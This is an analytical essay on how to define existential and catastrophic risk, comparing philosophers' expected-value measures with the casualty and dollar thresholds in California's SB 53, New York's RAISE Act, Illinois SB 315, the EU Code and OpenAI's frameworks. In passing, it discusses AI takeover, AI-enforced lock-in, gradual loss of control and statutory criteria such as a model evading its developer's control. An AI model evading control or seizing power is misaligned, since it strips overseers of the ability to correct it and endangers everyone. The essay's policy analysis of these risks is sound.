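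Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Such control might make the future very long and low-risk but not good, because it might also be the permanent dictatorship that the expected-value definition counts as a catastrophe.

A more general reply is that we don't know what the background risk will be. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that giving humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. Even a 1% chance would make the future worth at least 100,000 centuries in Thorstad's units. But Thorstad calculates that if the risk is constant, even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than two in a million per century.

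The possibility of such low risk matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is always 20% a century and a 10% chance that it is always 0.1%. The expected value of the future is then about 104 centuries, compared with 4 if we were certain the risk was always 20%, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. If we consider every level of risk from zero to 20% equally likely, the expected value is infinite. Thorstad's argument for a small future therefore requires us to be fairly sure that the risk won't be close to zero.

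## Does the measure make preventing existential catastrophe the first priority?

If the expected value of the future is finite but enormous, even a small reduction in the chance of losing it is very valuable. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom first used this idea to weigh speed against safety. He argued that utilitarians should care less about how soon humanity settles space than about the probability that it ever does. Delay still matters on this view, because very advanced technology could let a huge population live happily across the part of the universe we can reach, and each year of delay loses a year of those lives.

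He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It applies when we act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it doesn't cover what we owe to our friends and families.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction, which he calls a trajectory change. Thomas Edison sped up development by inventing the light bulb, since somebody else would have invented it later. The US Constitution is more like a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and has been hard to change ever since. Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example of a trajectory change. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk matters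 more than speeding up development, but he hadn't compared it with other trajectory changes, such as lasting improvements to values or institutions. Preventing extinction would do far more good than making the future a millionth better, but it might also be far harder.

Bostrom replied by email that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". If futures range continuously from bad to good, we need a more complicated calculation. He saw some reason to expect two groups, since extinction is all or nothing and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. He also warned that philosophers can keep weakening a principle until they are left with only the correct but useless "do what is best".

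### Two ways to change expected value

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi show what Maxipok leaves out by splitting an action's effect in two. They compare the action, x, with a baseline, b, in which somebody wastes the same time or money. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and no existential catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If the future is worth zero after an existential catastrophe, the action changes expected value by

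(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Preventing existential catastrophe can conflict with maximising expected value. In a case called Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and leave the world less diverse, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If a surviving future would otherwise be worth 100 and extinction worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

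- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- Total: −4

The world government lowers expected value from 99 to 95, so someone who compared only expected values would reject it. Maxipok still recommends it, because it would remove the 1% risk of extinction and the 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% or 90%.

The result depends on the risk passing within a century. If the 1% risk returned every century and the world government would remove it permanently, six centuries would be enough to reverse the result. Without the world government, the chance of surviving that long is about 94%, so the expected value is 94 instead of 99.

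To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi turn it into a strict claim about the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. The claim is that any action that is near-best in its overall impact must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can have some exceptions and still be worth following if it gives better advice than the alternatives. Strong World Government is one exception, but it doesn't show how common such exceptions are.

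The strict claim needs a premise they call Dichotomy, that whatever we do, the value of the future will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some particular high value. They also assume that differences within each group of futures are very small compared with the gap between the groups. This second assumption is demanding, though they call it fairly innocuous. In Strong World Government, the surviving futures are worth 95 and 100 and extinction is worth zero, and Maxipok gives the wrong answer even though the two groups are far apart. Suppose the most we can do is lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Making every surviving future 1% better is then worth about as much. In that case, Maxipok is reliable only if the good futures we can choose between differ by much less than 1%.

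### Would surviving societies converge?

One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the best possible value will eventually achieve 90%. The argument compares civilisations to objects passing a planet, which fall into orbit or hit the ground if they come close enough and otherwise escape. If societies behave like this, few will end up with a middling share of the best possible value.

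MacAskill and Assadi ask us to imagine an immortal dictator with complete control of the world. This person could want almost anything and would have no rivals to force a change. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. People in freer societies could also fail to discover what is valuable, or discover it and still act in their own interests.

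A more sophisticated argument for convergence relies on growing wealth. Suppose a person's utility is

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. The function f levels off as x grows, while g keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. For example, let f(x) = 1,000 × ln x and g(y) = y. One more unit spent on themselves adds about 1,000/x to their utility, which drops below 1 once x passes 1,000. They will therefore spend everything above 1,000 on moral goods, or 99.9% of a fortune of one million. Somebody who cared a thousandth as much about moral goods would keep the first million, but they would still give away 99.9% of a billion. In a rich enough future, even weak moral motives could direct nearly all resources.

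That doesn't mean the resources would do any good. Some selfish desires don't level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. The desire to be the richest person alive fades once someone achieves it, but if many people have it, they can compete forever. People with sincere moral motives can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill the cosmos with temples to their god. The argument makes it plausible that rich people will pursue something on an enormous scale, but Dichotomy holds only if nearly all of them pursue the right thing or nearly all pursue the wrong thing.

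### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Convergence would be less important if most decent futures were already close to the best. This could be true if value has an upper limit. A limit would also help with undefined expected values. On one such theory, the value of a future is f(W), where W is everyone's total welfare and f always rises with W but never passes the limit.

The idea fits common sense. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia where a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. They can't think of any future so good that they would trade this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

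MacAskill takes this concern seriously even when the odds are much better. In a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he compared a guaranteed utopia of this kind with a gamble offering a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he finds taking it problematic. He added that theories on which extra happy people count for less and less are also very problematic, and that he has no positive view he is excited about.

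To support Maxipok, a limit has to be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it. It also has to be high enough that the world isn't already close to it, or there would be little to gain from surviving.

Another difficulty is that the universe may already contain a lot of welfare, for example in alien civilisations. Suppose the value of total welfare W is f(W) = W ÷ (W + 1), which approaches 1 as W grows. If nobody else exists, a future with 10 units of welfare is worth only 1.8 times as much as a future with 1 unit. If aliens already have 1,000 units, adding 10 units is worth about 9.9 times as much as adding 1. With a large enough background, a bigger future is again almost proportionally better, and most futures no longer come close to the best.

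Bad futures are a worse problem. Suppose we are heading for a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before then or make that hell ten times as large. MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad. If so, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. This suggests that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

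That combination can imply that we should promote extinction, which no supporter of Maxipok would want. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If a utopia in one of them is nearly as good as a future can be, but a hell grows worse with every star system it fills, then even a one in 10^22 chance of the largest hell makes the expected value of survival negative. Such a hell may be unlikely, since most beings would presumably end their lives if they could, but its probability would have to be below about one in 10^22 to avoid this result.

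### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true if the best futures are so good that everything else is worth almost nothing in comparison. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that aims to produce valorium would have an enormously good future, and other futures would be worth close to nothing in comparison. To make this precise, they ask whether likely uses of resources that have positive value, but fall well short of the best, are worth on average less than a thousandth as much as near-best uses.

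We need to compare the best uses of matter with the ones that people or AI systems are likely to choose. It isn't enough to point out that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because people can reliably produce very rare arrangements, such as working cars.

The evidence on this is thin, even if we assume that only good and bad experiences matter. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light and sound rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical intensity, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works similarly. Both could be true if the large differences are between kinds of experience. For example,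 holding your newborn child might be far better than eating ice cream, even though holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If you would choose the guarantee, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had. But you might be unable to imagine the best possible experience. We evolved to feel intense pain because an injury can end our chances of reproducing within minutes, while nothing could improve them as much so quickly. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little anyone knows.

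### Divided resources and uncertainty

Dichotomy can fail even if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If groups that produce valorium control 30% of the resources, the future achieves roughly 30% of its potential value, and if they control 60%, it achieves roughly 60%.

We might be able to influence these shares. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it does, groups producing valorium will control 30% of resources. If the best future is worth 100, raising their share by one percentage point adds 0.8 to the expected value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3.

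If thousands of groups made their choices independently, their successes and failures would average out, and most surviving futures would be worth about the same. There would then be two peaks again, and it would be hard for anyone to move the upper one. But if all the groups descend from a few countries or AI companies, their choices probably won't be independent, and the values of those few countries or companies will matter a great deal.

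Another objection to Dichotomy is that we are uncertain about all these questions. If we don't know whether the future's possible values cluster around two peaks or spread widely, our overall distribution has plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is not conclusive, because the possibility that Dichotomy is true could still dominate the calculation if much more is at stake in that case.

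To know whether preventing existential catastrophe comes first, we'd have to compare the stakes on different theories of value, and there's no agreed way to do that. We could assume that the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same on every theory. Then the stakes are no higher on a theory that rates the best uses far above the rest. We could instead assume that the theories agree about something minor, such as how bad it is to stub your toe. Then a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest counts for much more than one on which they are ten times better.

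MacAskill and Assadi reply that the toe-stubbing method would leave the expected value of the best use of resources undefined. A theory with a ratio of 100,000 would have stakes about a hundred times higher again, and it doesn't seem a hundred times less likely. Likewise, going from 100,000 to ten billion raises the stakes by more than it seems to lower the likelihood. Each more extreme theory therefore outweighs the last.

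### Would anything except a catastrophe last?

Maxipok might be right for a different reason. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually, while extinction is permanent. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, illustrates this worry with cavemen, who would have wasted their time trying to improve the distant future.

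Strong World Government shows how much this matters. Suppose civilisation would otherwise last a billion years, and the 5% harm from the world government halves every thousand years. The total harm then equals the loss of about 72 years of civilisation, while a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 10 million years. Maxipok gives the right answer by a very large margin. If instead there's some chance that the harm is permanent, the world government is worth having only if that chance is below 20%, because a 20% chance of a permanent 5% loss is an expected loss of 1%, the same as from the extinction risk.

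MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways lock-in could happen. In the first, people or AI systems use advanced AI to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, the AI enforcers could make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places and check later versions against the originals. In the second, groups divide up space and keep what they have, because the distances between stars make a star system much easier to defend than to attack.

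Earlier events could also have permanent effects by influencing a later lock-in. A dictator whose power is secure for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and by then might have the AI needed to stay in power forever.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the same problem in the debate that Tremlett hosted. He worried that the effects of improving values and institutions are much more likely to fade than the effects of preventing extinction, unless there is a lock-in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He put the chance of passing a point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth at perhaps 1% to 5%. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said that much depends on what "lock-in" means and that he hadn't thought about it much.

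Even if Mogensen is right, the conclusion isn't quite Maxipok. If only extinction has lasting effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity might form such a civilisation. So this argument gives no reason to work on AI alignment, which many supporters of Maxipok put first.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

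If lasting improvements are possible, we need to know how much they could add. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill divides the task into Surviving and Flourishing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) expresses this as a formula:

expected value ≈ S × F

S is the probability of getting through this century without an event that practically guarantees a future of near-zero value. F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

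In an example that MacAskill says is close to his own view, the chance of survival (S) is 80%, and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best feasible future. Overall expected value is then 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

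In general, the ratio between the two gains is

S × (1 − F) ÷ ((1 − S) × F)

The first four rows below use figures from the series and its supplement. The last row is for someone who expects most surviving societies to converge on something close to the best.

| S | F | Gain from one more point of F, relative to one more point of S | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
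| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The ratio of 36 also depends on how good we assume the best feasible future to be. If we assumed it was half as good, F would double to 20% and the ratio would fall to 16, even though the world and our options would be the same. Certain survival is easy to define, but the best feasible future is an extreme case that nobody can describe in any detail.

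The shortfall in flourishing isn't a catastrophe by Greaves's definition either, because the expected value of 8% already includes the likelihood that surviving civilisations will do badly. Moving from 8% to 80% would be an existential eucatastrophe, but failing to do so wouldn't count as a loss. Someone who only tried to prevent large falls in expected value could therefore miss the greatest opportunity to raise it.

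Forethought gives another reason to favour flourishing, because the worlds we save from catastrophe may not be very good. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or a badly run one, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that our world is the badly run one. The future we saved is then worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% we would have guessed.

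The correlation could also run the other way. If AI needs much less computing power than we think, a takeover is more likely, but a good future could also produce more value from the same computers. Forethought finds the first argument stronger but admits this is debatable.

Bentham's Bulldog, who works for Forethought, uses a model without averages. It assumes a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that survivors reach a near-best future, with all other surviving futures worth 1% as much as a near-best one. He calculates that the extinction risk reduces expected value by as much as a 1.9% fall in the chance of a near-best future would. His numbers actually give about 1.2 percentage points, which makes his case slightly stronger.

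### Is a bad lock-in already an existential catastrophe?

Supporters of Maxipok can reply that much of the work on flourishing already counts as work on existential risk. In his email to Beckstead, Bostrom pointed out that becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. If most lock-ins that do lasting harm destroy 90% or more of the future's value, a person who follows Maxipok will try to prevent them anyway.

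The strength of this reply depends on where we draw the line between survival and catastrophe. On a scale where the best feasible future is 100%, Forethought counts a future as near-zero only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship worth 1% of the best feasible future therefore counts as survival, and preventing it counts as work on flourishing.

For example, S could stay at 80% and F at 10% if survivors had a 10% chance of a future worth 91% and a 90% chance of being locked into one worth 1%. As before, perfect flourishing would add 72 points to expected value and certain survival would add 2. If the futures worth 1% are counted as existential catastrophes, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe drops from 80% to 8%. Eliminating existential risk would then raise expected value from 8% to 91%, a gain of 83 points, while perfecting the remaining futures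 would add only 0.7 points. Perfect flourishing added 36 times as much as certain survival before this change in definition, but eliminating existential risk now adds about 115 times as much as perfecting the remaining futures, although every future has the same value and probability as before.

These ratios are therefore a poor guide to what anyone should do. Preventing the dictatorship does the same amount of good whichever category it belongs to. The reply also doesn't cover moderate losses, such as the 5% in Strong World Government or a division of space that leaves half of it badly used. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the value we could save lies in moderate losses. MacAskill and Assadi want us to pay attention to any event if the decisions surrounding it could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

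### Which is easier to change?

Beckstead's original point was that we can learn little from a problem's size about how much good we can do by working on it. MacAskill agrees that this is the strongest objection to his view, which is why he claims only that flourishing is comparable in priority to survival.

There are good reasons to expect survival to be easier to influence than what the world becomes if we survive. People don't want to die, so more of them may support preventing a catastrophe once they understand the danger. Governments with very different values could agree not to end the world and still disagree about what it should become. Forethought adds that a single company or country can often reduce existential risk alone, by stockpiling protective equipment or paying for alignment research, while rules on AI rights or the settlement of space may require international agreement.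 People might also oppose AI rights out of self-interest. Many decisions on these issues will come later, when AI may do the relevant research better than we can now. If superintelligent AI arrives within three years, a new field studying them might not be ready in time to help.

On the other hand, flourishing may be more neglected because the public is already concerned about survival. At the $10 million that American agencies assign to a life, removing a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies would be worth more than $1 trillion. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but sees that sum as evidence of demand that governments haven't met. Both Tremlett and Christopher Clay, who took part in the debate that Tremlett hosted, doubted this use of the $10 million figure. Government departments use it to choose between small safety measures, and the same government would pay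 far more to rescue a few hostages.

In the same debate, MacAskill said he is most moved by the history of work on AI risk. He was once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, and there were almost no organisations to fund or work for. Years of research and new organisations proved him wrong. This is encouraging, but we would also want to know how many other fields that seemed hopeless never made progress.

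Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, suggested that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. If so, people who work on them will face powerful opponents, and the field is less neglected than it looks. John thought the best opportunities might be changes that don't shift power until far in the future, because few people compete for power that far ahead. MacAskill's answer to whose values should win is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes its major decisions after careful reflection.

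Forethought estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected. Taken at face value, these estimates together favor work on flourishing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A claim that the two have roughly equal priority makes sense only if progress on flourishing is far harder, or if the estimates deserve little trust.

We could avoid such multipliers by comparing particular projects. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a project that cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points does as much good as one that raises F by 0.0125 percentage points. We might be able to estimate the first effect roughly for a project such as a stockpile of protective equipment, but nobody knows how to detect the second.

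## Why do laws and AI companies count deaths and dollars instead?

Laws need something that people can check, and a court couldn't fine a company for failing to raise the value of the future by a hundredth of a percentage point. The American laws on advanced AI therefore define catastrophe by the number of people killed or injured and the value of property lost. AI companies repeat these thresholds in the documents they publish to comply with the laws, and some also use higher thresholds of their own.

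### Current definitions

The other state laws follow California's SB 53. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

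The harm also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

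A high death toll alone doesn't make an incident a catastrophe under SB 53. If a hundred patients died because a hospital relied on a model's bad advice, the incident wouldn't qualify, because the model would have done none of these things.

New York amended its law in 2026 to match California's. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered "critical harms", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required a closer causal link. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses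 California's test and adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as lost property. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds as California's law. The enacted version closely follows the other two states' definitions and also requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

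The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI selects "systemic risks" by characteristics such as the size and speed of their effects, whether those effects cascade and whether they can be reversed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the Code's four systemic risks as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

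OpenAI has two definitions of catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to comply with the Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. That framework says the company's older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The older framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

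| | People | Money | Single incident? | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Materially contributes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same, excluding lost share value | Yes | Same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Yes | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | No fixed sum | No | Risk stems from the model |
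| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property | Yes | Materially contributes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No | Not part of the definition |

The second OpenAI definition may not last. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

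Anthropic and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, have frameworks too. Whatever thresholds they choose, California's SB 53 requires both to manage risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, because it applies to any company that has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties doesn't follow from any theory of ethics. An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the threshold at 100. That draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law lowered the threshold but requires all the casualties to come from one incident.

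### Higher thresholds in research

Researchers who study global disasters usually mean much larger events by "catastrophe". In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. They left the range between these figures undecided and didn't think much depended on it. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order.

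MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets its threshold for catastrophe between these figures and the legal ones. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see how others answered and can then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, the experts estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels of severity between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

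If organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, it stays above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. MIT notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most established systems for managing risk.

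We can learn very little about lost expected value from these numbers. A disaster that destroyed slightly more than $100 billion of property, and from which everybody recovered, would destroy less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Even if the future were worth only 400 years like the present one, and value were proportional to output, the disaster would remove about 0.00025% of the future's value. A 10% chance of it would then be an expected loss of 0.000025%. A 10% chance of extinction would be an expected loss of 10%, which is 400,000 times as much. Both would appear in the survey as a 10% chance of catastrophe. We also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks, because many of them might happen in the same futures.

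The survey is still closer to an expected-value approach than the state laws are, because its definition of catastrophe includes losses that kill nobody. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. But the definition doesn't require a collapse of democratic norms to last, even though most of the expected value lost depends on whether the collapse is permanent.

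### The case for counting

Coroners can establish how many people died, and insurers can estimate what was destroyed, without agreeing on how much future generations matter. These measurements aren't always easy. Covid-19 falls short of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths if we count only confirmed deaths, but goes well past it on estimates of how many more people died than would have died without the pandemic. This disagreement is about evidence, so people with different moral views could still settle it in the same way.

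If California had instead defined catastrophe as the loss of half the future's expected value, each company would have to assign values to possible futures, and would presumably choose values that made its products look safe. Even an honest company could ignore most disasters. The hypothetical pandemic that killed 50 million people reduced the future's expected value by only 1.5%, so a company would have no duty to assess whether its models might help cause one. A government has a duty to protect its citizens from being killed, whether or not their deaths affect the distant future.

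Counting deaths and dollars also makes it easier to decide who is responsible. When a chemical weapon kills 60 people, investigators can look for conversations in which a model helped someone make it. New York's law explicitly allows a developer to argue that somebody else caused the harm. It is hard to imagine a court deciding which of several rival companies, or the governments that encouraged them, had lowered humanity's prospects by 3%.

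SB 53 shows what legislators want from a definition. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, but a definition based on expected value would do badly on all three criteria.

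However, a law that counts deaths is less objective than it first appears, because companies have to act before anyone dies. They must assess whether a risk of 50 casualties is "foreseeable and material", and SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a material risk has to be. Two experts could disagree about this as much as they would about any expected value. New York penalizes companies for failing to publish the right documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents or breaking their own frameworks. It doesn't penalize them for causing a catastrophe, so a court might never have to count deaths.

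The thresholds also imply a value judgement. If 50 deaths and $1 billion are each just enough to qualify, they are equivalent for the purposes of the definition, which implies a price of $20 million per death.

| | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
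| MIT survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper figure | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |

The highest price these definitions imply for a life is about a thousand times the lowest, though the comparison is rough because some of them count injuries as well as deaths. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes 100 deaths equivalent to $1 billion. The draft of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act had exactly those thresholds, perhaps by coincidence. Nobody seems to have intended most of these prices. Setting thresholds for both deaths and dollars puts a price on a life, usually without any discussion, even when people prefer counting because it avoids questions of value.

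### What the counts miss

The AI-backed dictatorship in the three-futures example kills nobody, so the state laws would count it as a catastrophe only if enough property were lost. An AI system that seized power by itself would probably steal or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the laws would then cover it. People who used AI to gain permanent power legally might steal nothing, so the laws might not cover them. SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. If Congress and the president lawfully used AI to make their own power permanent, the result would not be a catastrophe under that law, no matter how much of the future's value was lost.

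A threshold for single incidents can also miss losses that build up slowly. If a model helped ten separate attackers and each killed 40 people, 400 people would be dead, but no single incident would have passed the threshold. The earlier draft might have covered these attacks if they were part of one scheme. Even that wording would hardly cover what Chin calls gradual loss of control, where people hand over one decision after another and no single decision causes the harm.

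The requirement that harms be measurable can exclude political losses in particular. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles the risk of persuasion outside that framework. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, presumably because the EU Code lists it. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may do more good than testing them beforehand.

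Finally, the state laws put 51 deaths and human extinction in the same category. A warehouse fire that kills 51 people is terrible, but it leaves nearly everything else about the future unchanged. SB 53 does allow companies to set several thresholds in their frameworks, so a company could set a separate one for irreversible harm. OpenAI's condition that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" only partly separates irreversible harm from other harm, because an instantaneous harm qualifies even if the world recovers within a year.

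### Could a count stand in for lost expected value?

None of this would matter much if disasters with higher death tolls reliably destroyed more of the future. Suppose a disaster kills d people, and N equally valuable lives would otherwise follow. Let h(d) be the chance that a disaster of that size ends in extinction or some other permanent loss of nearly everything. The lost share is then roughly

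d ÷ N + h(d)

With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, 50 deaths contribute half a trillionth of a percentage point through the first term. The death count is therefore a useful proxy only if h rises with the number of deaths. It must rise towards the top of the scale, since h is 100% when everybody dies. But the laws set their threshold at the bottom, where a disaster that kills 500 people may be no more likely to end civilisation than one that kills 50.

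Past recoveries are some evidence about h. The Black Death killed roughly a third or more of Europe's population, and European society recovered. This suggests that even enormous death tolls need not cause permanent collapse, though no past society had to recover while AI systems controlled its weapons or economy. The record is also biased toward recovery, because nobody would be left to study a disaster that killed everyone.

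A count could be a poor measure of the loss and still work as an alarm. Suppose that only one in a thousand incidents above the legal threshold would lead to a permanent loss if nobody reacted. Reacting to the other 999 would still be worthwhile, because a disaster that kills more than 50 people is worth preventing anyway. How often the alarm fails to go off matters more. If half of all routes to a permanent loss involve no deadly incident until it is too late, the threshold misses that half, and lowering it from 50 deaths to 10 wouldn't help. To estimate the real share, researchers would have to work through many detailed scenarios and check which of them produce early casualties. The share is probably different for engineered diseases than for a gradual transfer of power.

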